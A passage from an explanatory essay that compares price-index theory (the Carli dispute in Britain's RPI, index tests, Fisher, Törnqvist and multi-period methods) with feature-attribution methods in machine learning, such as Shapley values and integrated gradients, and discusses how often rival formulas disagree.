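Diewert lists three problems with the economic approach. It treats a group of goods as separable from everything else people buy, which may be wrong. The assumed formula for tastes may be a poor approximation. And buyers may not minimise costs at prices they take as given. The model above also holds only if people buy goods in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor.

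Real behaviour easily breaks these assumptions. In the third year, the household bought more coffee than bread to rebuild its stocks, although in the model it always buys equal amounts at equal prices. Purchases differ from consumption whenever people stock up, which is also when chained indexes drift.

Levell (2014) reports in *Is the Carli index flawed?* that Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) also rejects the cost-of-living interpretation of its indexes, which it regards as measuring the cost of goods. He adds that every household has its own cost-of-living index, so somebody must decide how to combine them.

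### The Carli formula in the Retail Prices Index

In Britain, a dispute over one test has affected pensions, student debts and government bonds. The country has two well-known measures of inflation. The Retail Prices Index (RPI) dates from 1947, and the Consumer Prices Index (CPI) follows a method developed by the European Union. Both start from nearly the same sample of prices.

At the lowest level of a price index, which might cover 800-gram unsliced white loaves in the south-east of England, the ONS knows what shops charge but not how much people spend in each. It can't use the Fisher or Törnqvist index there, so it takes an unweighted average. The Carli index is the arithmetic mean of the price ratios, and the Jevons index is their geometric mean. According to Levell, the RPI used Carli for 27% of its lowest-level indexes and Jevons for none, while the CPI used Jevons for 63% and Carli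 for none.

Suppose a loaf costs £1 in one shop and £1.25 in another. The shops swap prices one month and swap back the next. The price ratios are 1.25 and 0.8 each time, so the Carli index rises 2.5% each month. The two rises compound to 5.06%, although both loaves cost what they did at the start. The Jevons index correctly shows no change. The Carli index always fails the time reversal test in this upward direction, unless all prices change in proportion.

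The Carli index is also never below the Jevons index, and for modest price changes it is higher by about half the variance of the price ratios. In 2010 the ONS changed how it sampled clothing prices, which spread the ratios further apart. The part of the gap between the RPI and CPI that came from the formulas then rose to 0.9 percentage points a year, from an average of 0.5 between 2005 and 2009.

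The ONS opened a consultation in October 2012. In his report on British price statistics, Diewert (2013) said his most important recommendation was that the RPI drop the Carli formula. He proposed replacing it with either the Jevons formula or the geometric mean of the Carli index and the corresponding harmonic mean. The second option is the result of applying Fisher's method for repairing a formula that fails time reversal. The ONS concluded in January 2013 that the Carli index "did not meet international standards".

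It nevertheless left the RPI unchanged for the sake of people whose contracts and bonds depended on it. In March 2013 it began publishing a new index, RPIJ, which was the RPI with Jevons in place of Carli. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, removed the RPI's status as a national statistic. Britain had by then become unusual in using the Carli formula. A survey of 27 other European countries found none that used it in their national index.

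### Did the tests settle the matter?

Levell thinks the Carli formula should be dropped, but his paper shows how much judgement the decision involved. He compared five formulas on 14 tests. The Jevons index passed all 14, while the Carli failed three: time reversal, circularity, and a new test based on shops that swap prices and then swap back. So the Jevons beats the Carli however one weighs these 14 tests. But all five formulas pass the tests that Eichhorn and Voeller thought indisputable.

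Levell wrote the new test because Diewert had called an older version "suspect". That version required the index to show no change as soon as the shops swapped prices. But a loaf from a pleasant shop isn't the same product as a loaf from a bad one, so a swap may be a real change for shoppers. If the shops swap back, this objection no longer applies.

He also points out that the overall RPI and CPI fail the time reversal test because of the formulas they use at higher levels, whichever formula they use at the lowest level. Replacing the Carli formula would reduce the RPI's upward bias but would not make the index pass.

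A statistician might ignore the tests and ask which formula better estimates the average price ratio among all products. If every product counts equally, the Carli index is unbiased and the Jevons index is too low on average. This is the best argument for the Carli formula, but the Jevons index varies less from sample to sample, and the average that matters probably gives more weight to products on which people spend more.

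Levell tested this with British households' barcode scans of bread and alcohol from 2010. For each product type, he drew 30,000 samples at each of several sizes and measured how far the Jevons and Carli formulas were from the spending-weighted average. Jevons came closer for alcohol in every month. For bread, which formula came closer depended on the month, the sample size and the month chosen as the base. An earlier study using alcohol purchases from 2003 to 2011 generally favoured Carli. Neither study covered clothing, where the choice of formula matters most.

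Diewert had argued that the economic approach, which is based on the cost of living, can't apply where nobody knows the quantities. Levell disagrees. He uses something like the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them, and finds that the economic approach favours Jevons. His verdict against the Carli formula therefore rests on both the tests and an economic argument that Diewert thinks can't be made.

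### Who gained and who lost

From 1998 to 2013 the RPI rose by an average of 2.9% a year, and RPIJ would have risen by 2.5%. Over 15 years, a pension of £10,000 would grow to about £15,350 at the first rate and £14,480 at the second.

The government could choose which index to use for different payments. It moved benefits, public pensions and tax thresholds from the RPI to the CPI, but kept using the RPI for student loans and beer duty. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions and prefers the RPI, complained about this. It also reported that the courts had stopped the telecoms company BT from switching some of its pensions to the CPI.

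In January 2019 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, in *Fix RPI or risk breaching statutory duty*, called this "index-shopping" and recommended that the government use a single measure of inflation. The committee also accused the Statistics Authority of risking a breach of its legal duties by leaving a known error in place. The error, a 2010 change in how the index treated clothing prices, had added 0.3 points a year to the RPI, according to Wired-Gov's *Retail Price Index must be fixed, says Lords Committee* (2019). Commuters and students paid more as a result, because rail fares and student loan interest followed the RPI, while people who owned RPI-linked bonds gained.

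The committee was less decisive about the Carli formula itself. The TUC says it found that experts disagreed and might never agree. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* had put the formula's effect at about 0.7 points a year. Geoff Tily, a TUC economist, replied that the intellectual case against the RPI "is not strong" and that many of the ONS's other complaints about it were red herrings, according to UK Parliament transcripts.

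According to Parallel Parliament's *Inflation Debate* (2019), Lord Turnbull explained the time reversal test to the House of Lords using a price that rises by 25%, then falls by 25%, and doesn't end where it started. No formula could bring that price back to its starting point, since £1 would become £1.25 and then about 94p. The test actually concerns a price that returns from £1.25 to £1, which is a fall of 20%, and every formula passes it when there is only one price.

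The statisticians also couldn't apply the test on their own. To repair the RPI, the Authority had to consult the Bank of England, which might need the Chancellor's approval because of the effect on bondholders. In the same debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, another peer called it "cowardly and ludicrous" that the ONS wouldn't ask the Chancellor because it expected him to refuse.

In November 2020 the Treasury and the Authority announced that the RPI would adopt the methods of CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes homeowners' housing costs, in February 2030. The last of the bonds that give the Chancellor a veto matures that July, but its payments follow the RPI with an eight-month lag, so the change will come too late to affect them. On that timetable, the RPI still uses the Carli formula in 2026. The argument about the formula has continued since the decision. Leyland (2024), in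 *Elementary Index Formulae*, a draft for an official advisory panel, aimed to give lay readers a balanced account of each formula's advantages and disadvantages.

### Many periods at once

A newer dispute concerns data from shop tills, which record the price and quantity of every product sold. Because quantities are available even at the lowest level, an office no longer needs the Carli or Jevons formula there. The 2004 international manual recommended linking Fisher, Walsh or Törnqvist indexes from one period to the next. In a draft chapter for its successor, Diewert (2021) concedes that this advice "does not always work out too well" because of chain drift.

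The alternative is to calculate the price levels of many periods together, and new tests were introduced for the methods that do this. Diewert uses seven, adapted from a 2019 list by Zhang, Johansen and Nygaard. The two that matter most here require periods with the same prices to have the same price level, and periods with the same quantities to have the same quantity level. The other five cover the scale of prices, the scale of quantities, the units, the order of the goods and the order of the periods.

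| Method | Same prices, same price level | Same quantities, same quantity level | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained Fisher | Fails | Fails | Order of periods |
| GEKS | Fails | Fails | None |
| O'Donnell, average prices | Fails | Passes | Scale of prices |
| O'Donnell, geometric | Fails | Passes | None |
| SPQ | Passes | Passes | None |

GEKS takes each period in turn as the base, compares every other period with it using the Fisher formula, and averages the results geometrically. SPQ, the method Diewert favours, measures how far each pair of periods is from having proportional prices or proportional quantities. It then links all the periods through the most similar pairs and calculates a Fisher index for each link.

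SPQ's levels are circular, and it passes both identity and the equivalent of the fixed basket test. The previous section's theorem doesn't rule this out, because SPQ's comparison of two years may depend on data from other years, which the theorem didn't allow. Because of this dependence, data for a new month can change the results for old months, but most countries don't revise their consumer price indexes. Diewert and Shimizu consider the problem of linking new periods to old ones unsolved. Diewert has also withdrawn his claim that SPQ is guaranteed to be free of chain drift. If some goods go on sale repeatedly while others follow steady trends, the method may link the periods in a way that suits only the second group.

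The economist Christopher O'Donnell starts from different axioms. He calls an index "proper" if it is the ratio of two quantity levels, each calculated by the same function. The function must never fall when a quantity rises, and it must double when all quantities double. Any such index is circular. But O'Donnell's axioms allow infinitely many functions, and he says the choice among them is generally "a matter of taste".

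Diewert replies with a story about a prime minister who dislikes the latest inflation figure and asks the chief statistician to change the weights. She can refuse only if the weights meet some generally accepted standard, because if the choice is a matter of taste, she has no reason to put her taste above the prime minister's.

He also has technical objections. One of O'Donnell's practical indexes values each period's quantities at the average of all periods' prices. If inflation makes prices in one period a hundred times higher, that period dominates the average. In a comparison of countries, a country that reported its prices in a smaller currency unit would dominate in the same way. O'Donnell's other index is geometric, so it falls to zero if a single product is no longer sold.

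But Diewert thinks O'Donnell is right to begin with quantities. When a product wasn't on sale, we know the quantity sold was zero, but not what the price would have been. He also admits that other researchers may prefer other axioms to his seven, and that another measure of similarity could lead SPQ to link different periods. So he can give the chief statistician a defensible standard, but not the only one.

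### Official advice

The chief statistician would point to an international manual. Six international organisations jointly produced the current one on theory, the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), and Diewert led the drafting. His draft of its chapter on tests contains both lists, of 20 and 17 tests, and the mild preference for the Fisher index. Diewert has therefore supplied many of the tests, recommended the change to the RPI and led the writing of the official theory. The consensus behind the advice is less independent than the involvement of six organisations suggests, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

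Nearly 60 countries sent detailed comments on a companion volume about practice before the United Nations Statistical Commission endorsed it as an official standard in March 2020, according to the IMF's *Update of the Consumer Price Index Manual*. The volume's opening chapter, the IMF's *An Introduction to CPI Methodology*, leaves each country to decide whether its index should measure the cost of living or only the change in prices, and says that an index for raising pensions might use the spending of pensioners alone. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS evidence to the Economic Affairs Committee* argued that no single index can meet every need, since managing the economy and measuring the effect of inflation on households require different indexes.

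National offices also have to work with the data they can get in time. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* describes an index that mostly uses the Jevons formula at the lowest level and a fixed-basket Lowe index above that. A Fisher index would require data on what Canadians bought this month, and the office has to publish before those data are available.

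## Is a price index itself an attribution?

The Fisher index, which its defenders justify with tests, is also a Shapley value. The model being explained has two features, the list of prices and the list of quantities, and its output is the logarithm of total spending, ln(p·q). Last year's prices and quantities are the baseline, and this year's are the input. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the two features' scores have to sum to the log of the ratio of this year's spending to last year's.

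With two features there are only two orders in which to change them. If prices change first, spending goes from p⁰·q⁰ to p¹·q⁰, and prices contribute the log of the Laspeyres index. If quantities change first, prices then take spending from p⁰·q¹ to p¹·q¹, and they contribute the log of the Paasche index. The Shapley value is the average:

φ(prices) = ½ ln(Laspeyres) + ½ ln(Paasche) = ln √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = ln(Fisher).

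For the household that bought coffee and bread, the figures are:

| Order | Spending | Prices contribute | Quantities contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices first | $20 → $30 → $22 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 | ln 0.733 = −0.310 |
| Quantities first | $20 → $16 → $22 | ln 1.375 = 0.318 | ln 0.8 = −0.223 |
| Average | | 0.362 | −0.267 |

The two averages sum to 0.095, the natural log of the spending ratio, 1.1. Converting each average back from logs gives the Fisher price index, 1.436, and the Fisher quantity index, 0.766.

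The two orders give values 0.087 apart because prices and quantities interact. The Shapley value splits this joint effect evenly, as it split the loan applicant's 4 points. With a single good there is no joint effect, since ln(pq) = ln p + ln q is a sum of one-feature functions, so every method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity gives the plain price ratio. Diewert describes the usual tests as generally extending the properties of that one-good ratio to many goods.

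### Siegel's formula and Shapley's

Irving Siegel published the general version in 1945, eight years before Shapley's theorem. He wanted to split the change in a total into any number of factors. Changing n factors one at a time gives n! sets of indexes, one for each order. The indexes in each set multiply to the change in the total, but separately they fail the time reversal and factor reversal tests. Siegel noticed that the geometric mean over all the orders passes both tests. Corrado Gini had already given the formula for three factors in 1937.

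De Boer (2008), in *Energy decomposition analysis*, concludes that Siegel and Shapley "used the very same reasoning", Siegel for products and Shapley for sums. With three factors, Siegel's exponents are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the same as the weights in Shapley's formula. De Boer proposed calling the method the Siegel–Shapley decomposition, and the published version is titled *Generalized Fisher index or Siegel-Shapley decomposition?* (2009).

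Energy economists had reached the method by starting from Shapley's formula, which Ang, Liu and Chung used in 2004 to build what they called a generalized Fisher index. Their example was carbon dioxide from seven Korean industries, where emissions depend on the size of the economy, the mix of final demand, production technology and emissions per unit of output. De Boer observed that the size of the economy multiplies everything else, so its log is a separate term and it contributes a factor of 2.107 whatever order the four are changed in. The other three interact, and emissions per unit of output contribute a factor between 0.747 and 0.758 depending on the order, with an average of 0.753.

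Economists now use the same calculation well beyond energy. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend it for any quantity that combines its inputs nonlinearly, because simpler decompositions often depend on the order of the inputs and need not add up to the total. Anthony Shorrocks, the third person named in the title, extended the Shapley value to decompositions of inequality.

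The attribution still depends on the choice of output. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) concerns banks that forecast loan losses by multiplying the amount at risk, the probability of default and the share lost in a default. Suppose the forecast was $8 and the true expected loss was $1, because the forecast used twice the true probability and four times the true share lost. Shapley values in dollars attribute $2.50 of the $7 gap to the probability. LMDI, an index method from energy economics, calculates Shapley values for the log of the loss, then rescales them to add up to the gap in dollars. It attributes $2.33 to the probability, since ln 2 is a third of ln 8. Both attributions are complete, meaning they add up to $7, but the rescaling makes LMDI violate the linearity axiom.

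### Matching the tests to the axioms

Completeness corresponds exactly to the product test, because if scores sum to the log of the spending ratio, their exponentials are indexes that multiply to the spending ratio. Frisch noted that the product test alone doesn't restrict the price index, so completeness alone doesn't either.

Symmetry is harder to match to a price index test. In its usual form, it applies only when two features have equal values, which prices and quantities rarely do. Factor reversal is closer to the anonymity axiom in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), under which relabelling the features relabels the scores and changes nothing else. Swapping the lists of prices and quantities leaves spending unchanged, so anonymity requires the quantity index to use the same formula as the price index, with prices and quantities swapped. If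 completeness also holds, the two indexes multiply to the spending ratio, as factor reversal requires.

| Requirement on an attribution | Test of a price index |
|---|---|
| Scores sum to the change in output | Product test |
| The same, plus anonymity | Factor reversal |
| A feature that doesn't change scores zero | Identity, when the feature is prices |
| The same, plus completeness | Fixed basket, when only prices change |
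| Swapping input and baseline reverses every sign | Time reversal |
| Scores from A to B and from B to C sum to those from A to C | Circularity |
| Linearity | None |

The third row comes from applying Shapley's dummy axiom to the value function. If prices are the same in both years, switching to the new prices never changes spending, so prices score zero and the index is 1. Applying the axiom to the model itself wouldn't give this result, because spending always depends on prices.

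Linearity has no counterpart because it compares different models, and a price index has only one. The remaining requirements don't single out the Fisher index. The Sato–Vartia index, a relative of the Törnqvist index, also passes the product, factor reversal, identity, fixed basket and time reversal tests. For our household it gives 1.4367, while the Fisher index gives 1.4361. The Shapley calculation uses only the four spending totals, $20, $30, $16 and $22, while Sato–Vartia also uses each good's share of spending.

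The table also gives a shorter proof that identity, fixed basket and circularity conflict. Suppose prices change first, while the household keeps its old basket, and quantities then change at the new prices. The price score must be 0.405 in the first step, by the fixed basket test, and zero in the second, by identity. If quantities change first, the price score must be zero and then 0.318. Circularity requires both totals to equal the score for the direct comparison, which is impossible because one is 0.405 and the other is 0.318.

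The same argument applies beyond spending. **If a complete method gives unchanged features a score of zero, its scores can add up across intermediate baselines only when the model has no interactions.** Baseline Shapley and IG are both complete and give unchanged features a score of zero. So if a lender uses either method to compare an applicant with an average customer, and the average customer with an ideal one, adding the two sets of scores generally won't give the scores for comparing the applicant directly with the ideal customer.

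### The Divisia index

In 1925 the French economist François Divisia started from prices and quantities that change continuously. Over a short moment, the proportional change in spending is

d ln(p·q) = Σ wᵢ d ln pᵢ + Σ wᵢ d ln qᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of spending that goes on good i at that moment. The first sum is the change in the price index and the second is the change in the quantity index. Adding up the first sum from last year to this year gives the log of the Divisia price index. As Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, points out, the price and quantity indexes multiply to the spending ratio by construction.

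This is a path method applied to ln(p·q). The gradient with respect to the price of coffee is the quantity of coffee divided by total spending, and multiplying that by a small change in the price gives the coffee term in the first sum. IG makes the same calculation along a straight line. The result depends on the path:

| Path from last year to this year | Price index |
|---|---|
| Prices change first, then quantities (Laspeyres) | 1.500 |
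| Quantities change first, then prices (Paasche) | 1.375 |
| Straight line in prices and quantities (IG) | 1.449 |
| Prices and quantities grow at constant rates | 1.437 |

Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, found that every index comparing two periods results from following some such path. A path can also return to its starting point. For example, coffee could double in price, the household could cut its purchases from 10 pounds to 6, and then the price could fall back and purchases recover. Every price and quantity would be back where it started, but the index would have risen by 9%. Each further lap would add another 9%, just as laps of the unit square changed the scores of x₁ and x₂.

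The last two rows of the table show a weakness in IG. It gives 1.449 if the analyst enters the features in dollars and pounds but 1.437 if the analyst enters their logarithms, because a path of constant growth rates is a straight line only in logs. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent this, since it covers only changes of unit and zero point. An applicant's income could likewise get a different IG score if it were entered in logs, even if the model's predictions were identical. Baseline Shapley values avoid the problem because they use only the corners, where every feature has its old or its new value.

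IG is also the limit of a chained index. The Fisher index compares the two years in one step and gives 1.436. If we stop halfway along the straight line, when coffee costs $1.50 and the household buys 8 pounds, the Fisher indexes for the two halves multiply to 1.446. More stops bring the product closer to IG's value of 1.449. Sun and Sundararajan describe the equivalent for attributions, in which Shapley's method, averaged over random routes through a grid, approaches the straight-line method as the grid gets finer.

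In economics, though, prices and purchases really did follow a path through intermediate values, and more frequent data would reveal more of it. The straight line in IG is a convention. The applicant's record was never halfway between the baseline and its actual values, and a photograph of a butterfly doesn't start as a black image and gradually brighten.

### When the path doesn't matter

*Growth Accounting* (Hulten, 2009) restates a condition for path independence that Hulten proved in 1973. The condition requires a "potential function" whose gradient supplies the terms that the index adds up. This function must be homothetic or linearly homogeneous, depending on the application. A consumer with homothetic tastes buys goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor.

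If a household minimises its costs under the cost function from the coffee example, the share-weighted sum of price changes at any moment equals the change in the log of the cost of one unit of living standard. Adding these changes up gives an index of 1.436 again, however prices moved in between. Such a household could not follow any of the paths in the table, because the purchases on those paths don't fit the prices it faces.

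Oulton calls the assumption of homothetic tastes unattractive because poorer households spend a larger share of their money on food. He still regards the Divisia index as the ideal that practical indexes should approximate.

Attributions can also be path independent, but for a different reason. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) proves that the path is irrelevant if the model is a sum of one-feature functions. That condition restricts the model, whereas Hulten's condition lets prices and quantities interact but restricts which combinations of them can occur.

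### A known function and a learned one

Sundararajan worked on attributing changes in spending before he worked on neural networks. His 2011 paper with Sun opens with the example of a firm that imports a good. The firm's spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the end attributes a total of 130.5, well above the actual rise. The straight-line method and the Shapley method both attribute 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate.

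The two methods agree because this function is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the methods always agree if a function is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of a single feature, and that they sometimes disagree for any other function. Our household's spending in dollars is multilinear, so both methods split the $2 rise into $8 from prices and −$6 from quantities. The log of spending is not a sum of this form, which is why IG gives 1.449 while the Fisher index is 1.436.

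Knowing the function therefore reduces the need for axioms. Sun and Sundararajan say that a method should suit the function, and that general uniqueness theorems may not be enough to choose one. For multilinear functions, five axioms (dummy, additivity, anonymity, affine scale invariance and a rule about signs) uniquely determine the scores. The same axioms allow a range of scores for x₁ × x₂², which is not multilinear. Their paper requires a function that is "deterministic, not learned from data". Six years later, Sundararajan and two colleagues applied the straight-line method to deep networks, which are learned from data and seldom multilinear.

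An index also has an agreed list of factors, though the grouping can still change the result. Sun and Sundararajan imagine an advertiser who pays $1 a click for search adverts and 1 cent a click for adverts on other websites, and gets 100 clicks from each. Both prices then double. Search clicks stay at 100, but clicks on the other adverts rise to 10,000, so the average cost per click falls from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents. Spending rises by $299. If the two kinds of click are separate goods, prices account for $150.50 of the rise. If the only features are total clicks and average cost per click, the same method gives prices a score of about −$2,397. The score is negative even though both prices rose, which is also how Drobisch's index failed.

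Splitting the features further changes Shapley values too. Suppose coffee doubles in price, bread triples, and the household again buys 6 pounds of coffee and 10 of bread. The Fisher index, with all prices as one feature, is 2.562. If each price and each quantity is a separate feature, the price scores add up to an index of 2.569. The gap is small with two goods and a simple function, but an image has thousands of pixels, and there is no standard way to group them.

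### A total and a prediction

The price score of 0.362, which corresponds to a 43.6% increase, doesn't describe what would happen if only prices changed. The new prices raise spending by 50% at last year's quantities and by 37.5% at this year's, and a real household would adjust its purchases anyway. This is rarely a problem for a statistical office, because it publishes the index as a summary of a change that has already happened.

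The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues has a trivial counterpart for price indexes. If coffee cost $1 a pound last year and costs $1 now, its index is 1 under every formula, whether the price is rising or falling this week. That gives no information about next week's price, but nobody concludes from it that the price of coffee is steady. The team that used Shapley values to judge clinical-trial rules did draw that kind of conclusion from scores near zero.

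Some uses of an index involve a counterfactual. Raising a pension by the index so that a pensioner can live as well as before relies on a claim about how much money that would take. To support that claim, economists need to assume a cost-minimising buyer as well as apply the tests. Sun and Sundararajan are similarly cautious about attributions, saying that their method explains past changes and isn't set up to predict, although its results might help guide decisions.

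### Restricting what can vary

The impossibility results in both fields depend on how much can vary. In Eichhorn's result on price and quantity levels, prices and quantities can move independently, and in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues the model can vary almost as freely.

Smaller changes bring the formulas closer together for both price indexes and attributions. If coffee rises by 10% instead of doubling, and the household cuts its purchases by 10% instead of 40%, the gap between the log Laspeyres and log Paasche indexes shrinks from 0.087 to 0.0025. The gap falls about 35-fold because it depends on the product of the two changes. For a smooth model, the gap between IG and baseline Shapley also shrinks faster than the distance to the baseline. But the formulas can agree with each other without being informative about the model. Making them informative requires a limit such as the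 one on curvature.

Economists can derive their restriction from a theory of how people shop and test it against what people buy. There is no comparable theory of which functions a lender's network might have learned, so anyone relying on a limit to its curvature has to measure that limit or build it into the network.

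## How much do the rival formulas differ in practice, in each field?

Rival formulas give closer results when the changes they describe are smaller. A statistical office usually compares this year's prices with last year's, but an attribution method may compare a photograph with an all-black image, which is a much larger change.

Two analysts' results can differ because they use different formulas with the same reference point (the base year for a price index, the baseline for a feature attribution) or because they use the same formula with different reference points.

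### Twenty-five years of American spending

In his 2026 reply to O'Donnell, Diewert applies twenty formulas to official American data on household spending in 15 categories, such as health care and clothing, from 2000 to 2025. He reports quantity indexes, which measure how much more people consumed. Total spending grew 3.04-fold. Dividing 3.04 by a quantity index gives the matching price index, so a 1% gap between two quantity indexes is also a 1% gap between their price indexes.

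The table gives consumption in 2025 as a multiple of consumption in 2000. The direct Törnqvist figure and the linked Paasche figure aren't in the paper but can be calculated from its data.

| Formula | 2025 compared directly with 2000 | Linked year by year |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 2.004 | 1.81777 |
| Paasche | 1.752 | 1.80840 |
| Fisher | 1.874 | 1.81308 |
| Törnqvist | 1.822 | 1.81285 |

These figures are good for comparing formulas but not for measuring American growth. In the paper's appendix, housing and utilities have the same prices as "other nondurable goods" in every year. This looks like a copying error, and it affects the results.

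When linked year by year, the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes differ by 0.013% after 25 years, although Fisher passes all 20 tests on Diewert's first list and Törnqvist passes 11. The Laspeyres index, which fails time reversal, ends only 0.26% above Fisher.

The formulas differ much more in the direct comparison, where Fisher is 2.9% above Törnqvist and Laspeyres is 14% above Paasche. Most of this comes from one category, recreational goods and vehicles, which includes televisions and computers. Its prices fell by 68% and purchases rose more than ninefold. It made up about 3.5% of spending in both years, but at 2000 prices it would have made up 16% of spending in 2025. Without this category, the gap between Laspeyres and Paasche would be 2%, and the gap between Fisher and Törnqvist would be 0.15%.

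The same category also affects the measured fall in consumption during the pandemic. In 2020, Americans bought 24% less transport and 21% more recreational goods. At the prices of 2000, the extra electronics almost made up for the missing flights and restaurant meals, and consumption fell by only 0.5%. At the prices of 2025, it fell by 3.7%. The Fisher index also depends on the comparison year. It gives a fall of 1.9% if we compare 2019 and 2020 each with 2000, and 3.3% if we compare 2020 directly with 2019.

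### Changing the base year

For the Fisher index, the choice of reference point matters more than the choice between Fisher and Törnqvist. On the same data, Fisher consumption growth is 87% (2.5% a year) if we compare 2025 directly with 2000, but 81% (2.4% a year) if we link the years in between.

Time reversal ensures that growth between 2000 and 2025 is the same whichever of those two years is the base, but growth from either year to one in between can still depend on the base. For example, consumption grew by 25.6% from 2000 to 2012 with 2000 as the base, but by 29.8% with 2025 as the base.

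The Törnqvist index does better here despite failing more tests. Its direct and linked results differ by 0.5%, compared with 3.4% for Fisher. Diewert notes that spending shares in these data followed nearly straight-line trends, which helps keep the Törnqvist index close to circular. Its advantage could disappear with other data.

Methods that treat all the years together also disagree. GEKS, which averages the Fisher results over every possible base year, gives 1.843. The Geary–Khamis method, which values every year's purchases at a single set of average prices, gives 1.795. According to Diewert, using a fixed set of prices amounts to assuming that all goods are perfect substitutes. He also fitted two simple models of spending shares to the data. The model that assumes perfect substitutes gives 1.783, and the one that assumes no substitution between goods gives 1.805. The second model fits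 slightly better, but both explain about 98% of the variation in spending shares, so fit is a weak reason for choosing between them.

O'Donnell's two proposed practical indexes differ by about one percentage point on average, which Diewert thinks is enough to matter for monetary policy. The gap was smaller in 2025, when the growth rates were 3.1% and 2.9%.

### Two formulas can agree and both be wrong

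Linked indexes of individual products in a shop can drift because sales of each product, unlike annual totals for broad categories, do not change smoothly.

In the coffee example, the linked Fisher index ended at 0.973 after one cycle, although every price was back where it started. Suppose the same cycle happens every month, with purchases returning to normal before the next rise. After a year, the linked Fisher index is 0.72 and the linked Törnqvist index is 0.71. The two formulas are about 2% apart, and both wrongly report that prices have fallen by more than a quarter. **Close agreement between formulas is therefore weak evidence that either of them is right.**

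Comparing many periods together removes most of this drift, but Diewert and Shimizu point out that it worsens the problem of products coming and going, since distant months may have few products in common. Diewert also cites evidence from 2025 that methods like SPQ, which link the most similar periods, can drift when the data cover single products that often go on sale. For the annual American data, SPQ links each year to the next, so it gives the same result as the linked Fisher index.

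### Approved formulas that differ widely

The near-agreement of Fisher and Törnqvist also depends on which formulas economists have chosen to compare. Both belong to a family with one adjustable number, r:

P = [Σ sᵢ⁰ (pᵢ¹/pᵢ⁰)^(r/2)]^(1/r) × [Σ sᵢ¹ (pᵢ¹/pᵢ⁰)^(−r/2)]^(−1/r),

where sᵢ⁰ and sᵢ¹ are the shares of spending that go on good i in the two periods. Setting r to 2 gives the Fisher index, and letting r approach 0 gives the Törnqvist index. Every member of the family is exact for some flexible model of consumer behaviour, so the economic approach approves of them all. Economists call such indexes superlative.

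In 2006 the economist Robert Hill showed that the agreement fails when r is large. As r grows, the formula gives more weight to the goods with the most extreme price changes. In the limit it equals the geometric mean of the largest and smallest price ratios, and the other goods have no effect.

In the American data, those two ratios are 2.44, for "other services", and 0.32, for recreational goods. Their geometric mean is 0.89, which would mean that prices fell by 11% between 2000 and 2025. The direct Fisher index rises by 62%. The economic theory that supports Fisher supports these formulas too, but no statistical office would use a very large r, because the result is absurd.

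### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna, Han and colleagues, is the best-known measurement of disagreement among attribution methods. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

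The data scientists didn't mind when the scores differed, and all but one thought that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable. They counted it as a disagreement if two methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy had a score in favour of the refusal under one method and against it under another.

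Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Three are enough to follow the results:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common.
- **Rank agreement** is the share that are also in the same position on both lists.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of all the features, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

One study compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and gradient times input. The data were news articles, photographs, German loan applications and records of criminal defendants. The models included logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. The study ran the methods that rely on random samples until more samples made little difference, so sampling noise shouldn't explain much of the disagreement.

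For a neural network that rated defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For those people, the features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Feature agreement was higher, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

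On the news articles, the top 11 words made up about a quarter of a typical text, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. The paper describes this as disagreement about more than 90% of the top features, which is an overstatement. If two methods' lists were the same except for a new word at the top of one, which pushed every other word down one place, they would share 10 of their 11 words but have a rank agreement of zero. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient times input was 0.61, when chance alone would give about 0.25.

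For photographs, agreement between methods varied with what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of the image, and 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. The methods differ as well as the features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping pixels, but it suggests that grouping can remove much of the disagreement.

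The disagreement was usually worse with more features, and similar or worse for neural networks than for logistic regression. These models are small by today's standards, but nuSHAP and SHAP also overlapped less on data with more features in the newer comparison described earlier.

### Which disagreements count?

Much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found is between methods that measure different things. In the data on defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and IG agreed strongly with gradient times input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. IG and gradient times input also take account of how far each feature is from its baseline.

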